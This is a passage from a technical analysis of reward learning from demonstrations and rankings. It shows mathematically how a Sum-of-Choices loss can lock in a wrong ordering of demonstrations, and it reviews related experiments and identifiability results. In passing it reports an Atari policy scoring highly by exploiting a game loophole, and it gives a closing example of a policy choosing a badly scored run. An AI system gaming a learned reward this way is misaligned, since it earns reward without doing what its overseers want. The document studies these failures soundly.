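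At $\gamma = 1$ this is the Sum-of-Choices equation, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is the maximum-entropy equation with the demonstrations included. For values in between, a small gap widens while $\alpha$ is greater than $1 - \gamma$ and narrows afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a small gap therefore widens early in training, while the agent's trajectories still hold more than half the probability, and then narrows. Large gaps start to narrow later, and a gap of 5 does so only once $\alpha$ falls below 0.14.

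### One true ranking outweighs the loop

Suppose now that the teacher also says that the careful run is better, and that this comparison enters the loss with the same weight as the Sum-of-Choices term. The Bradley-Terry loss moves both rewards towards the right order, each at a rate of $\sigma(g)$, so the gap changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \alpha \tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) - 2\sigma(g)$$

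For any wrong gap $g$, the ranking narrows the gap at a rate of $2\sigma(g)$, while the loop widens it at a rate of $\alpha\tanh(g/2)$. Since $\tanh(g/2) = 2\sigma(g) - 1$ and $\alpha$ is at most 1, the gap always closes at a net rate of at least 1. With a step size of 0.5, a gap of 5 disappears within ten steps. Once the careful run leads, the loop widens the correct gap.

At half weight, the comparison outweighs the loop at every gap. At lower weights, the loop can be stronger for a time if the gap is large and the agent's trajectories still have most of the probability. But $\alpha$ falls as training proceeds on fixed data, while the pull of an unsatisfied ranking does not, so in this model any positive weight eventually corrects the order.

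In this model, comparisons between fragments of the agent's own behaviour don't help prevent lock-in, because they change only the agent's rewards. But the ranking factor in Brown and colleagues' full formula would be enough to prevent it if that factor were a Bradley-Terry comparison, the obvious choice for two demonstrations.

A common safeguard against bad labels can undo this protection. Under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random, the loss discounts a label that strongly contradicts the model's ranking as probable noise, so the label's pull fades. The pull is 1.2 for a wrong gap of 1, 0.21 for a gap of 5, and 0.002 for a gap of 10. If the agent's trajectories hold most of the probability, the loop outweighs a true ranking at a gap of 5. A teacher who ranks the demonstrations before the gap grows would avoid this problem, unless the gap started large.

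### What shared weights change

All of these results assume that each reward can move independently. In a network, a push on one trajectory also moves others, by an amount that depends on how much their reward gradients overlap. The overlap is the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose that each demonstration has an overlap of $k$ with itself, that the two demonstrations have an overlap of $c$ with each other, and that the hurried and careful runs have overlaps of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the single agent trajectory. The Sum-of-Choices equation then becomes

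$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \alpha \left[ (k - c)\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right) - (h_1 - h_2) \right]$$

The first term is the self-reinforcing loop, which is weak when the network represents the two demonstrations similarly, because then $c$ is close to $k$ and raising one demonstration's reward raises the other's almost as much. The second term doesn't depend on the current ranking. It arises because training lowers the reward of the agent's failed run, which also lowers the reward of whichever demonstration resembles that run more.

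If the hurried run resembles the failure more than the careful run does, the second term counteracts the wrong order. With $k = 1$, $c = 0.8$, $h_1 = 0.3$ and $h_2 = 0.2$, the two terms balance at a gap of 1.1. A smaller wrong gap shrinks past zero, which corrects the order, while a larger one keeps growing. This assumes that the overlaps stay constant, which they generally don't in a deep network. The second term can also reverse a correct initial order. If the careful arm and the clumsy arm both move slowly, the careful run may lose reward because it resembles the failure.

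How much rewards move together depends on the reward model's design. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model built from the same language models. The first kind computes the reward by applying a linear layer to the network's internal representation of a response. In the paper's analysis, its training depends mainly on these representations, so responses with similar representations should gain or lose reward together. The second kind derives the reward from the probability the language model gives the response, and is more sensitive to the exact words. Raising one response's reward may then leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. The second kind is therefore closer to the free-reward model, at least for demonstrations that differ in wording, and should be more susceptible to the loop.

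Zombori and colleagues found that the pull towards one allowed answer persisted in a classifier with ten hidden layers. This is only partial evidence that the same happens in reward models, because a classifier has separate last-layer weights for each answer and can raise one answer's score without raising another's. A reward model has a single output, so it scores every trajectory with the same last-layer weights.

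### Optimisers, stopping rules and penalties

Whether small gaps stall also depends on the optimiser. Brown and colleagues trained their reward models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. A shrinking gradient therefore doesn't shrink the steps in proportion, and the 50 million steps calculated above could become far fewer. If the rewards were freely adjustable, though, AdamW would also equalise the updates to the two demonstrations' rewards, and the gap would hardly grow. In a network, the division applies to individual weights, each of which affects both demonstrations, so AdamW could either speed up or slow the gap's growth.

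Early stopping limits the growth of small gaps. In Brown and colleagues' procedure, a round of reward-model training ends when the loss has changed by less than 10% on three consecutive training steps. They used this rule with their own loss, but it can also be applied to the Sum-of-Choices loss. With starting rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0 and a step size of 0.5, the rule stops training after nine steps, when the gap has grown only from 0.1 to 0.15. In practice, each training step may change the rewards much more, because a small change in the score at each timestep adds up over a 1,000-timestep trajectory. Early stopping also doesn't reduce a gap that was large at the start.

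A penalty on large rewards can remove the gap. If the loss includes $\lambda/2$ times the square of each reward, the penalty shrinks the gap at a rate of $\lambda g$, while the loop widens a small gap at a rate of about $\alpha g/2$. The gap therefore shrinks once $\alpha$ falls below $2\lambda$. With two demonstrations and one agent trajectory, any $\lambda$ above about 0.012 eventually brings the gap to zero. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the gap settles at about 2.5, even if it started at 0.1. AdamW's weight decay shrinks the network's weights instead of its rewards, so these thresholds don't apply directly, but the effect should be qualitatively similar.

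The smoothness penalty that Brown and colleagues add to their loss instead penalises changes in reward from one step of a trajectory to the next, which makes the reward easier for the agent to learn from. If the network scores every step of the hurried run 0.005 too high, the reward doesn't change between steps and the penalty is zero, even though the error adds up to a gap of 5 over 1,000 steps.

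## Experiments with learners that weight data by their own scores

Brown and colleagues' training method, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), uses the per-demonstration loss. They tested it on four simulated tasks but did not run the Sum-of-Choices loss as a baseline, so the results show only how well an alternative to that loss works. Evidence about the loop itself has to come from other learners that weight their training data by their own scores.

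### The LEOPARD benchmarks

In two of the tasks, Half Cheetah and Ant, the agent makes a simulated animal run. In Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft, and in Cliff Walking it crosses a grid beside a cliff. The teacher was a program that gave demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward and sampled its answers to comparisons from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Each run alternated eight times between training the reward model and training the policy, and every setting had 16 runs with different random seeds.

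The first baseline was DeepIRL, a maximum-entropy method with a neural network as its reward model. When comparisons were also available, this baseline applied DeepIRL first and then the method of Christiano and colleagues. The second baseline, AILP, comes from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, which adds comparisons to a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. Brown and colleagues used AILP's loss functions but left out its initial exploration phase and its method for choosing which comparisons to request.

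The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, with the best-scoring setting of the better baseline.

| Task | LEOPARD, both kinds of feedback | Best baseline | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5650 | 1540 (DeepIRL, then comparisons) | 5020 | 1790 (DeepIRL) |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 (DeepIRL, then comparisons) | 580 | 849 (DeepIRL) |
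| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 (AILP) | −34 | −100 (AILP) |
| Ant | 2630 | 150 (AILP) | 3000 | 1780 (DeepIRL) |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD scored highest in every environment, and on Half Cheetah its lead was more than seven standard errors. With demonstrations only, DeepIRL scored higher on Cliff Walking, but the standard errors are 199 for LEOPARD and 102 for DeepIRL, so the difference could easily be chance. However, Brown and colleagues had removed 3 of the 16 LEOPARD runs as outliers because the agent's reward fell below −3,000 in some round from the second onwards. No DeepIRL run met that criterion. Including the three runs would probably have lowered LEOPARD's average, unless those agents had recovered by the last round. The choice of training length favoured DeepIRL, because its score of 849 is the best from four lengths and was picked after the results were in.

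DeepIRL's score on Cliff Walking drops from 849 to 1 when it trains on comparisons after the demonstrations. This fits Brown and colleagues' worry that a model trained in two phases forgets what it learned in the first. But the runs with both kinds of feedback also had only half as many demonstrations, and comparisons alone worked badly on this task even for LEOPARD, which scored −252.

These experiments reveal little about lock-in. By the calculations in the previous section, LEOPARD's loss narrows the reward gap and DeepIRL's leaves it unchanged, so comparing them cannot show what a loss that widens the gap would do. LEOPARD also received a complete and correct ranking of its demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and some of its advantage may come from that extra information. The demonstrations were the latest attempts of the best agents, so they were probably similar in quality,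 and ranking them wrongly would have done the policy little harm. A direct test would train a reward model with the Sum-of-Choices loss on unranked demonstrations of clearly different quality, and compare its ranking of them before and after training.

### The same weights in other learners

A single formula covers the Sum-of-Choices gradient and the learners in the next two experiments:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{x} q(x)\, \nabla \log p(x)$$

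The sum runs over the acceptable options, $p(x)$ is the model's current probability for option $x$, and $q(x)$ is the weight on that option. Training increases $J$. For the Sum-of-Choices loss, the options are the demonstrations, $p(x)$ is $P(x \mid T)$, and $q(x)$ is $P(x \mid D)$. This is the earlier gradient rearranged, because the gradient of an option's softmax log-probability is the gradient of its reward minus the probability-weighted average of the reward gradients over all options.

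A reinforcement learner that gets a reward of 1 for any acceptable option and 0 otherwise increases the total probability of the acceptable options instead of its logarithm. Its weight $q(x)$ is $p(x)$. For a single choice, its gradient is the Sum-of-Choices gradient multiplied by that total probability, so it points in the same direction but is smaller. Both methods give twice the weight to an option that is twice as probable.

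### Programs that reach the right result by accident

Guu and colleagues tried both kinds of weight on SCONE, a dataset of five-command instructions in three domains: Alchemy, Tangrams and Scene, which includes the man in the yellow hat. Each domain has about 3,700 training examples and 900 test examples. An answer counts as correct if the model's programs produce the right final state. On average, at least 1,600 wrong programs also produced the right final state for each example.

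Their remedy for self-reinforcement is the adjustable power $\gamma$ from the previous section. When $\gamma = 0$, all accepted programs the search has found get equal weight. The table shows the median percentage accuracy over five training runs, after all five commands.

| Weight on each accepted program | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its probability | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Its probability among accepted programs | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
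| The same, to the power 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Equal | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

The second row has the same weights as the Sum-of-Choices loss. Replacing them with equal weights raised accuracy by 9 points in Scene, lowered it by 11 in Tangrams and made little difference in Alchemy. In Scene, the intermediate power did worse than either extreme, which is hard to explain if self-weighting is simply harmful. Some of these differences may be noise, since each cell has five runs.

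Guu and colleagues suggest that equal weights help early in training, when the model's probabilities are unreliable, but reduce accuracy later, when the model is mostly right and its probabilities are informative. They propose starting with equal weights and gradually moving to self-weighting. In Alchemy, equal weights reached good accuracy in half the training time, although the final accuracy was similar.

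This cost should be smaller for demonstrations, which are all good, whereas equal weights on programs go mostly to lucky wrong ones.

Changing how the model searched for programs made a bigger difference than switching from self-weighting to equal weights. There are more than a quadrillion possible programs, too many to sum over, so the model searches for accepted ones where its own probabilities are high. It may never find a correct program with a low probability, and then training can't raise that probability. When Guu and colleagues made the search pick a random continuation 15% of the time and kept the self-weighting, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 33.5% in Scene, from 23.2% to 48.3% in Alchemy and from zero to 34.3% in Tangrams. A reward model with a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't have this search problem, so these results shouldn't count as evidence for the gradient loop.

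One training example shows how concentrated the probabilities can become. The instruction was for the man in the purple shirt and red hat to move next to another man. A model trained with the summed loss and ordinary search gave 89% of its probability to a program that moved person number 2 to position 2, which happened to be correct. The model with both remedies gave no program more than 12% and spread its probability over several, including correct ones. On new examples, the first model referred to people only by their position, not by their clothes, so it had learned a worse rule despite fitting this training example better. But the two models differ in both search and weighting, so the example can't show how much the weighting contributed.

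A difference in where the initial preference comes from also affects how well these results transfer to reward models. An untrained program writer favours short programs because each additional token multiplies the probability by a fraction. This alone produces the 100-to-1 odds in Guu and colleagues' example. Reward models would also be biased by length if demonstrations differed in length, since a network that scores every step slightly above zero prefers the longer run. Brown and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the length of every run.

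The second difference is that program writers train on thousands of examples with different accepted programs. Whenever an instruction mentions a yellow hat, a program that looks for yellow hats is among the right answers, whereas the lucky programs follow no consistent pattern. Training updates towards the lucky programs may therefore partly cancel, while those towards the right program add up. The reward model gets much less of this help from a teacher's demonstrations of one task. It gets the equivalent only if whatever makes one demonstration better than another also separates the demonstrations from the agent's failures, as the wiped area did in the earlier toy model.

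### Learners held back by a bad start

In the experiments with programs, nothing in an individual example tells the learner which accepted answer is right. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, found that self-weighting causes trouble even when the learner has exact information about which option is best. Their simplest learner chooses among $K$ actions with fixed rewards. It turns one adjustable score per action into probabilities with a softmax, and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. The push on the score of action $a$ is

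$$\pi(a)\,\bigl[r(a) - \bar{r}\bigr]$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's current probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average reward under the current probabilities. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 and probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.24. The best action beats it by the widest margin, but the second-best gets more than four times the push because it is five times as probable. The learner then moves towards the second-best action, where progress almost stops.

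Mei and colleagues ran this learner 20 times with six actions, random rewards and random starting probabilities. They called a start good if the best action had a probability of at least 99% after 30,000 steps. The learner quickly approached the best possible reward from good starts, but from bad starts it stayed near an inferior action, which they call a "gravity well", and took orders of magnitude more steps to reach 99%. They also prove that from some starts, the time to escape is at least inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability and to its reward advantage over the runner-up. Larger step sizes and rescaled gradients did not solve the problem. The same group's earlier paper, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), gives a three-action example in which swapping starting probabilities of 5% and 1% determines whether the learner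 gets close to the best action within 100 steps.

This learner always reaches the best action eventually, because the rewards favour it. The Sum-of-Choices loss, by contrast, treats all demonstrations as equally acceptable, as if each had the same reward. When the rewards can be adjusted freely, nothing then corrects a wrong order, so it lasts indefinitely.

Gravity wells show that exact rewards can take a long time to correct a bad start, yet in the earlier result one true ranking outweighed the loop within a few steps. The difference comes from the loss. Suppose there are two options, and the better one has a probability of 1% and a reward that is higher by 0.1. With Mei and colleagues' step size of 0.4, the expected-reward gradient needs about 1,350 steps to make the two probabilities equal, while a Bradley-Terry comparison from the same start needs about seven. The expected-reward gradient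 includes the probability of the better option as a factor, so its updates are smallest when the learner is most wrong, which is when the Bradley-Terry updates are largest.

If 10% of labels are random, that push fades, as calculated earlier, and a reward model can stay stuck much as Mei and colleagues' learner did.

To reduce the dependence on the start, they replace the softmax with what they call the escort transform:

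$$\pi(a) = \frac{|\theta(a)|^p}{\sum_{b} |\theta(b)|^p}$$

Here $\theta(a)$ is the score of action $a$. The factor $\pi(a)$ in the push becomes $\pi(a)^{1-1/p}$, up to a scaling shared by all actions. With $p = 2$, an action that is 100 times as probable gets only 10 times the weight, and with $p = 1$ the factor disappears. In tests with 10, 50 and 100 actions and 20 runs each, the learner with $p = 2$ consistently reached the best action quickly, while the softmax learner did much worse.

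The same substitution in the Sum-of-Choices formula, with $p = 1$, would push all demonstrations equally hard. But it would be an odd model of a teacher because it ignores the sign of a reward, so a demonstration whose reward started below zero would get pushed further down.

Neural networks showed the same plateaus. In a simulated four-room building with one goal worth 1 and four worth 0.7, the softmax learner easily got stuck because of the lesser goals. In a test with images of handwritten digits, where the reward was the probability the network gave to the correct digit, the softmax network hit plateaus even when its starting probabilities were nearly uniform, but the escort version did not. So the effect can occur with shared weights and noisy gradients, and it doesn't require a large initial preference. However, these networks, like Zombori and colleagues' classifiers, have a separate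 output for every option, but a reward model does not.

*Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reports a less controlled observation, from a softmax policy that learns to choose training samples for another network. With one type of random start, performance dipped around the fifteenth pass through the data, clearly on five of six measures. The paper attributes the dip to a gravity well, which may be right, but a temporary dip is weaker evidence than a learner that stays stuck.

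### When trusting one's own scores helps

Some imitation methods deliberately weight data by the learner's own scores. In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) wanted a robot to learn from a teacher who occasionally makes mistakes, without anyone labelling those mistakes. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each state, so a policy trained this way also learns the mistakes.

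The algorithm first trains a policy by ordinary behavioral cloning. It then trains a new policy on the same data, weighting each recorded action by its probability under the previous policy, so less probable actions count for less. It repeats this step several times. Within each round, the algorithm splits the data into separate parts, trains one network on each and averages their predictions.

Suppose that in some state the teacher takes the better action, wiping towards the corner, 70% of the time and wipes away from it 30% of the time, and that every policy fits its weighted data exactly. The first clone copies these frequencies. The next round multiplies them by weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a ratio of 0.49 to 0.09, or 84% to 16%. The better action rises to 93% after a second weighted round and 97% after a third. After $k$ weighted rounds, the probabilities are proportional to the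 original frequencies raised to the power $k+1$.

The same weighting makes the better action less likely if a single mistake is more common. If the better action appears 40% of the time and the mistake 60%, the better action's probability falls to 31% after one weighted round and 23% after two. But if the mistakes are spread over six different actions at 10% each, the better action rises from 40% to 73% in one round. To gain probability, the better action only needs to be more common than any particular mistake. Sasaki and Yamashina assume that mistakes have a small probability, and report policies much closer to the optimal one than ordinary clones.

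Like the reward-model loop, the algorithm amplifies its own scores, but these come from a policy already trained on the demonstrations. The first clone trains with every data weight set to 1, and each later round starts from new random parameters, so the random starting point has little influence on what gets amplified, provided each policy fits its data well. The algorithm amplifies actions that are frequent in the demonstrations, and frequency contains some information about quality if the teacher is usually right. The Sum-of-Choices loss starts amplifying before the reward model has learned anything about the demonstrations, so it first amplifies the random initialisation.

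Frequency can matter under the Sum-of-Choices loss too, if the network treats similar demonstrations alike. Suppose the teacher gives eight careful runs and two hurried ones, and all runs of a kind share a single reward. When the two rewards are equal, the careful runs together receive 80% of the upward push, so their shared reward rises four times as fast. Extending the earlier gap equation to $m$ careful and $n$ hurried runs, with $g$ now the careful reward minus the hurried reward, gives

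$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \alpha \tanh\left(\frac{g + \ln(m/n)}{2}\right)$$

With eight careful runs and two hurried ones, the careful runs overtake the hurried ones if they start less than $\ln 4 = 1.39$ behind. If they start further behind, the hurried runs' lead grows. To overcome an initial gap of 5, careful runs would have to outnumber hurried ones by about 148 to 1. So the loop can correct a wrong order when good demonstrations are common and initial gaps are small, but not when the gaps are large, as they may be over 1,000-step trajectories. These figures are for the simple model, and real networks will share rewards less neatly.

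*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) also assumes that most of the data come from an expert. Its method trains classifiers to separate expert behaviour from other behaviour, using labels the classifiers produce themselves. The paper points out that a classifier trained on its own labels reinforces its own errors. It therefore combines such labels with co-training, in which two classifiers supply labels for each other, so that one classifier's early mistakes don't directly become its own training labels.

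The method also uses a symmetric loss, meaning that the loss for calling an example good and the loss for calling it bad always add up to the same constant $c$. Some simple arithmetic shows why that helps with wrong labels, and why a majority matters. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels is right (here $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the agent's choice probability) and $\ell$ is the loss that the classifier would have under the right label, its average loss is

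$$\alpha \ell + (1-\alpha)(c - \ell) = (2\alpha - 1)\,\ell + (1-\alpha)\,c$$

When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, lowering this average also lowers the loss on the correct labels. Below 0.5, the classifier learns the reverse of the correct labels, and at exactly 0.5 there is nothing to learn.

An untrained reward model orders two demonstrations correctly half the time, so its scores carry no information about which is better. Labels from a second untrained network wouldn't supply that information. Two networks with independent random starts agree about a pair half the time, and each would then reinforce the other's random ordering. Co-training can stop a model from copying its own errors directly, but it needs data in which correct labels are more common than wrong ones.

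*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), a more recent method for learning from imperfect teachers, lets the robot extrapolate across actions near the one the person showed, because people enter noisy commands or overshoot the goal. The method addresses errors within a demonstration, but it trains a policy directly, so it does not test how a reward model ranks whole demonstrations against each other.

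### Ranking by added noise

Getting a ranking from outside the reward model avoids the learner's initial preferences altogether. D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), does this without asking a teacher. (This is Daniel Brown, not Jason Brown, the first author of the 2025 paper.) D-REX trains a behavioural clone on unranked demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. At a noise level of 0.25, for instance, the clone takes a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX records runs at several noise levels, labels every run with less noise as better than every run with more, and trains a reward model on those comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then trains a policy on the learned reward.

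More noise would make the table-wiping arm miss more patches and drop the sponge more often. The reward model would learn to give high scores to a clean table, because clean tables are common in runs with little noise and rare in the others. Training would not favor a feature that is equally common at every noise level. The reward model's random weights can't influence the labels, because the labels exist before the model sees any data.

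D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum checked the second assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and found that performance fell almost steadily with noise until it reached the level of random play. They then trained the reward models on 100 noisy runs per task, produced by clones of a single demonstration for each robot and ten for each game.

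The resulting policies scored higher than the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah the score was 973 against 188, and on the game Breakout it was 95 against 59. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5, below both the best demonstration (14) and the ordinary clone (8.6). On Q*bert, the policy scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole in the game, so that score is weak evidence of the learned reward's quality. The reported scores are also the best of three training runs per task, which may make the method look more dependable than it is.

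Brown, Goo and Niekum also calculate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each comparison rules out the weightings that disagree with it. If the comparisons are random, removing $x$ per cent of the possibilities takes about

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons, since each one halves what is left. Seven are enough to remove 99%. They note that nobody can sample random comparisons of this kind in practice. Comparisons between noise levels are likely to repeat much of the same information, because they all contrast competent behaviour with clumsier versions of it.

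That limitation affects how D-REX ranks the original demonstrations. D-REX never compares two runs with the same noise level, and it doesn't label the teacher's own runs at all. It can rank the careful run above the hurried one only if the careful run looks less like the noisy runs. A dirty corner would probably lower the hurried run's rank, since noisy runs leave dirt too. If the runs differed in speed instead, their order would depend on whether random actions make the arm faster or slower, which is unrelated to what the teacher wants.

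The learned rewards correlated fairly well with the true scores on most tasks, including on runs from agents better than the demonstrators. But those runs ranged from random to skilled play, and a reward model can correlate strongly with the true scores over such a wide range while ordering ten similar demonstrations almost at random. The two robots had only one demonstration each, so there were no demonstrations to order. The D-REX results therefore show that a reward model can learn a useful reward from an outside ranking of good and bad behaviour, but not that such a ranking puts several good demonstrations in the right order.

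## From a wrong order of demonstrations to wrong rewards elsewhere

A wrong order of the teacher's runs would do harm mainly if it also led to wrong rewards for runs that nobody demonstrated, since the arm needs those rewards too. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the reward model could carry its mistakes over to those runs, but don't say how. A linear reward model shows one way this can happen.

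### How one demonstration's accidents spread

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features. *Contact* is 1 if the sponge wipes the table, *circles* is 1 if the arm moves in circles, and *strokes* is 1 if it moves in straight lines. The teacher happened to use circles on the hurried run and strokes on the careful one, and doesn't care about either. The clumsy arm drops the sponge at once, so all three features are 0 for its run.

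| Run | Contact | Circles | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (demonstration) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful (demonstration) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy (agent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear reward is simply the run's list of features. Putting these lists into the Sum-of-Choices gradient shows how fast each weight rises:

$$\frac{dw_{\text{contact}}}{dt} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{circles}}}{dt} = \alpha\, P(\text{hurried} \mid D), \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{strokes}}}{dt} = \alpha\, P(\text{careful} \mid D)$$

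As before, $\alpha$ is the total choice probability of the agent's trajectories. Contact occurs in both demonstrations, so it receives both their shares, which make up the whole push. Circles and strokes split the same amount according to the model's initial preference. If circles starts with a weight of 1 and the other two features start at 0, the circles demonstration has a reward of 1, the other two runs have rewards of 0, and circles gets 73% of the first split.

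The next table shows the weights once the loss has fallen to 0.001. The last column covers the case where the arm traces circles in the air without touching the tabletop.

| Loss and initial gap | Contact | Circles | Strokes | Reward of the careful run | Reward of circles in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Choices, gap of 1 | 3.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Sum-of-Choices, gap of 0.1 | 4.06 | 2.46 | 1.71 | 5.77 | 2.46 |
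| Per-demonstration, gap of 1 | 4.73 | 2.92 | 2.81 | 7.54 | 2.92 |

In the first row, a run that cleans nothing gets a higher reward than the careful demonstration. If the weight on contact starts at 0, this error is permanent whenever the initial gap is above about 0.96, because the difference between the weights on circles and strokes then always exceeds the weight on contact. The error also affects ordinary wiping. On a new table, wiping in circles would score 3.3 higher than wiping in strokes, the same gap as between the two demonstrations.

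The last row shows that lock-in causes only part of the problem. The per-demonstration loss also gives circles in the air a reward of 2.92, against 0 for the clumsy run, although neither cleans anything. Any loss that raises the reward of the demonstrations above that of the agent's runs will reward features that happen to distinguish them. Lock-in makes this worse by giving most of the undeserved reward to a single accidental feature, which can then outweigh the feature that matters.

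If the agent starts tracing circles in the air, that run becomes an agent trajectory, and the next round of training lowers the weight on circles. Continued training on new behaviour may therefore correct the mistake. A deep network also learns its own features and may not represent circles and strokes separately. The example thus shows that a wrong order can spread, but not how often it does.

### A low loss with a demonstration ranked below the agent

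The Sum-of-Choices loss can also misplace a demonstration relative to the agent's own behaviour, even when the demonstrations are in the right order. This is what happens in the exploration failure with behaviours A, B and C. Brown and colleagues tell that story without numbers, but rewards of 0 for A, −1 for B and 6 for C fit it. The teacher has demonstrated B and C and ranked C above B, while the agent still does A. The loss is

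$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^{0}}{e^{-1} + e^{6}}\right) \approx 0.0025$$

Ranking C above B adds only 0.0009, so the total loss is close to zero even though A outranks B, which the teacher demonstrated as good. Brown and colleagues prove that a demonstration can score arbitrarily far below an agent trajectory, however low the Sum-of-Choices loss is. The Choose-Best-Average loss has the same defect. With B at −1 and C at 13, the average is 6 and the loss is again about 0.0025.

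More training corrects this very slowly. The Sum-of-Choices loss pushes A's reward down at a rate of 0.0025, while the ranking pushes B's down at 0.0009. With a step size of 0.5, the two rewards would take about 1,300 steps to become equal at these rates, and the rates fall as training goes on.

Because B lies on the way to C, a policy that moves towards C will at first mostly produce B, whose reward is 1 lower than A's. If the policy produces C with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its average reward is $6p - (1-p)$, which is above zero only if $p$ exceeds one in seven. Until then, reinforcement learning pushes the policy back towards A, so the agent may never discover C's higher reward.

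### What a low loss can guarantee

The loss that Brown and colleagues use in their own method rules out this failure once it is low enough. Their framework, reward-rational partial orderings (RRPO), treats each piece of feedback as a set of statements that one trajectory is better than another. For each trajectory that the teacher placed above others, the loss adds a term for choosing it from a set containing itself and everything below it. If the teacher placed $b$ above $a$, that term is at least

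$$\log\left(1 + e^{R(a) - R(b)}\right)$$

If the reward of $b$ is no higher than that of $a$, the exponential is at least 1 and the term is at least log 2 (about 0.69). No term can be negative, so a total loss below log 2 means every stated comparison has the right sign. In the example, the term for B over A is 1.31, so the total loss is above log 2.

Their theorem gives a margin for any level of loss. If the loss is at most $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ is the teacher's rationality coefficient, then

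$$R(b) - R(a) > -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\epsilon} - 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, a loss of 0.1 guarantees a margin of at least 2.25, and a loss of 0.01 guarantees at least 4.6. A loss of 1 guarantees only that no stated comparison is wrong by more than 0.54.

The bound applies to the total loss, so it becomes harder to meet as feedback accumulates. If eight demonstrations all beat 220 agent trajectories by the same margin, that margin must exceed about 7.8 for the total loss to fall below log 2. If a teacher contradicts an earlier answer about the same pair, the guarantee cannot apply, because the two answers together add at least 2 log 2 (about 1.39) to the loss, whatever the rewards are. The theorem is therefore most useful for small, consistent sets of feedback.

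It also covers only comparisons that the teacher made. It gives no information about the order of unranked demonstrations or about trajectories outside the data. In the linear example, the per-demonstration loss was 0.001, far below log 2, yet the arm could get a reward of 2.92 by waving in the air. Suppose a fourth feature records whether the arm knocks over a cup, which never happens in the training runs. The gradient for its weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay, and this initial preference persists without any feedback loop.

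### What more data would settle

More data would close some of these gaps but not others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain compatible with unlimited data from each kind of feedback. A reward is compatible with the data if it would make the teacher produce exactly that data.

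Unlimited noisy comparisons between whole trajectories determine the reward except on steps that can never occur and up to potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. These additions cancel along a trajectory, so trajectories that start in the same state keep their order. Noise helps if it follows the Boltzmann formula, because one can then infer the size of the reward gap between two trajectories from how often the teacher prefers each, whereas a teacher who never errs shows only which trajectory is better.

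Demonstrations from a perfect teacher constrain the reward much less. In states that the teacher never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as going there remains worse than the teacher's own choice. A Boltzmann-rational teacher takes every possible action some of the time, so unlimited demonstrations cover everything the arm can reach, and better runs appear more often. The frequencies of the careful and hurried runs would then show their right order. Two demonstrations labelled only as good don't show these frequencies, so lock-in can arise even where unlimited data would determine the right order.

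If an agent stays in one environment and can find an optimal policy, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because all the compatible rewards lead to optimal behaviour. This no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose that during the demonstrations, pressing hard cleans a stain half the time and smears it half the time. One reward gives 1 for cleaning and 0 for smearing, while another gives −9 for cleaning and 10 for smearing. Both average 0.5, so the teacher would behave the same under either. If a new sponge cleans the stain 90% of the time, pressing hard averages 0.9 under the first reward and −7.1 under the second.

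Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics differ, a reward compatible with the demonstrations can have any average value in the new environment. The network's starting weights and how training changes them then determine which of these rewards it learns. The proof requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Unlimited noisy comparisons of short fragments would rule out the second reward, because the teacher could compare cleaning and smearing directly.

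### Correct rankings and bad policies

A reward model with very few errors can still produce a bad policy. Suppose there are 1,000 possible runs, and the best has a true reward of 5. The model scores 999 of them exactly right but gives a reward of 10 to a run worth −10. Its average error across all runs is only 0.02, but a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose the bad run because it has the highest score. The regret, which is the true reward lost by following this policy instead of the best one, is 15.

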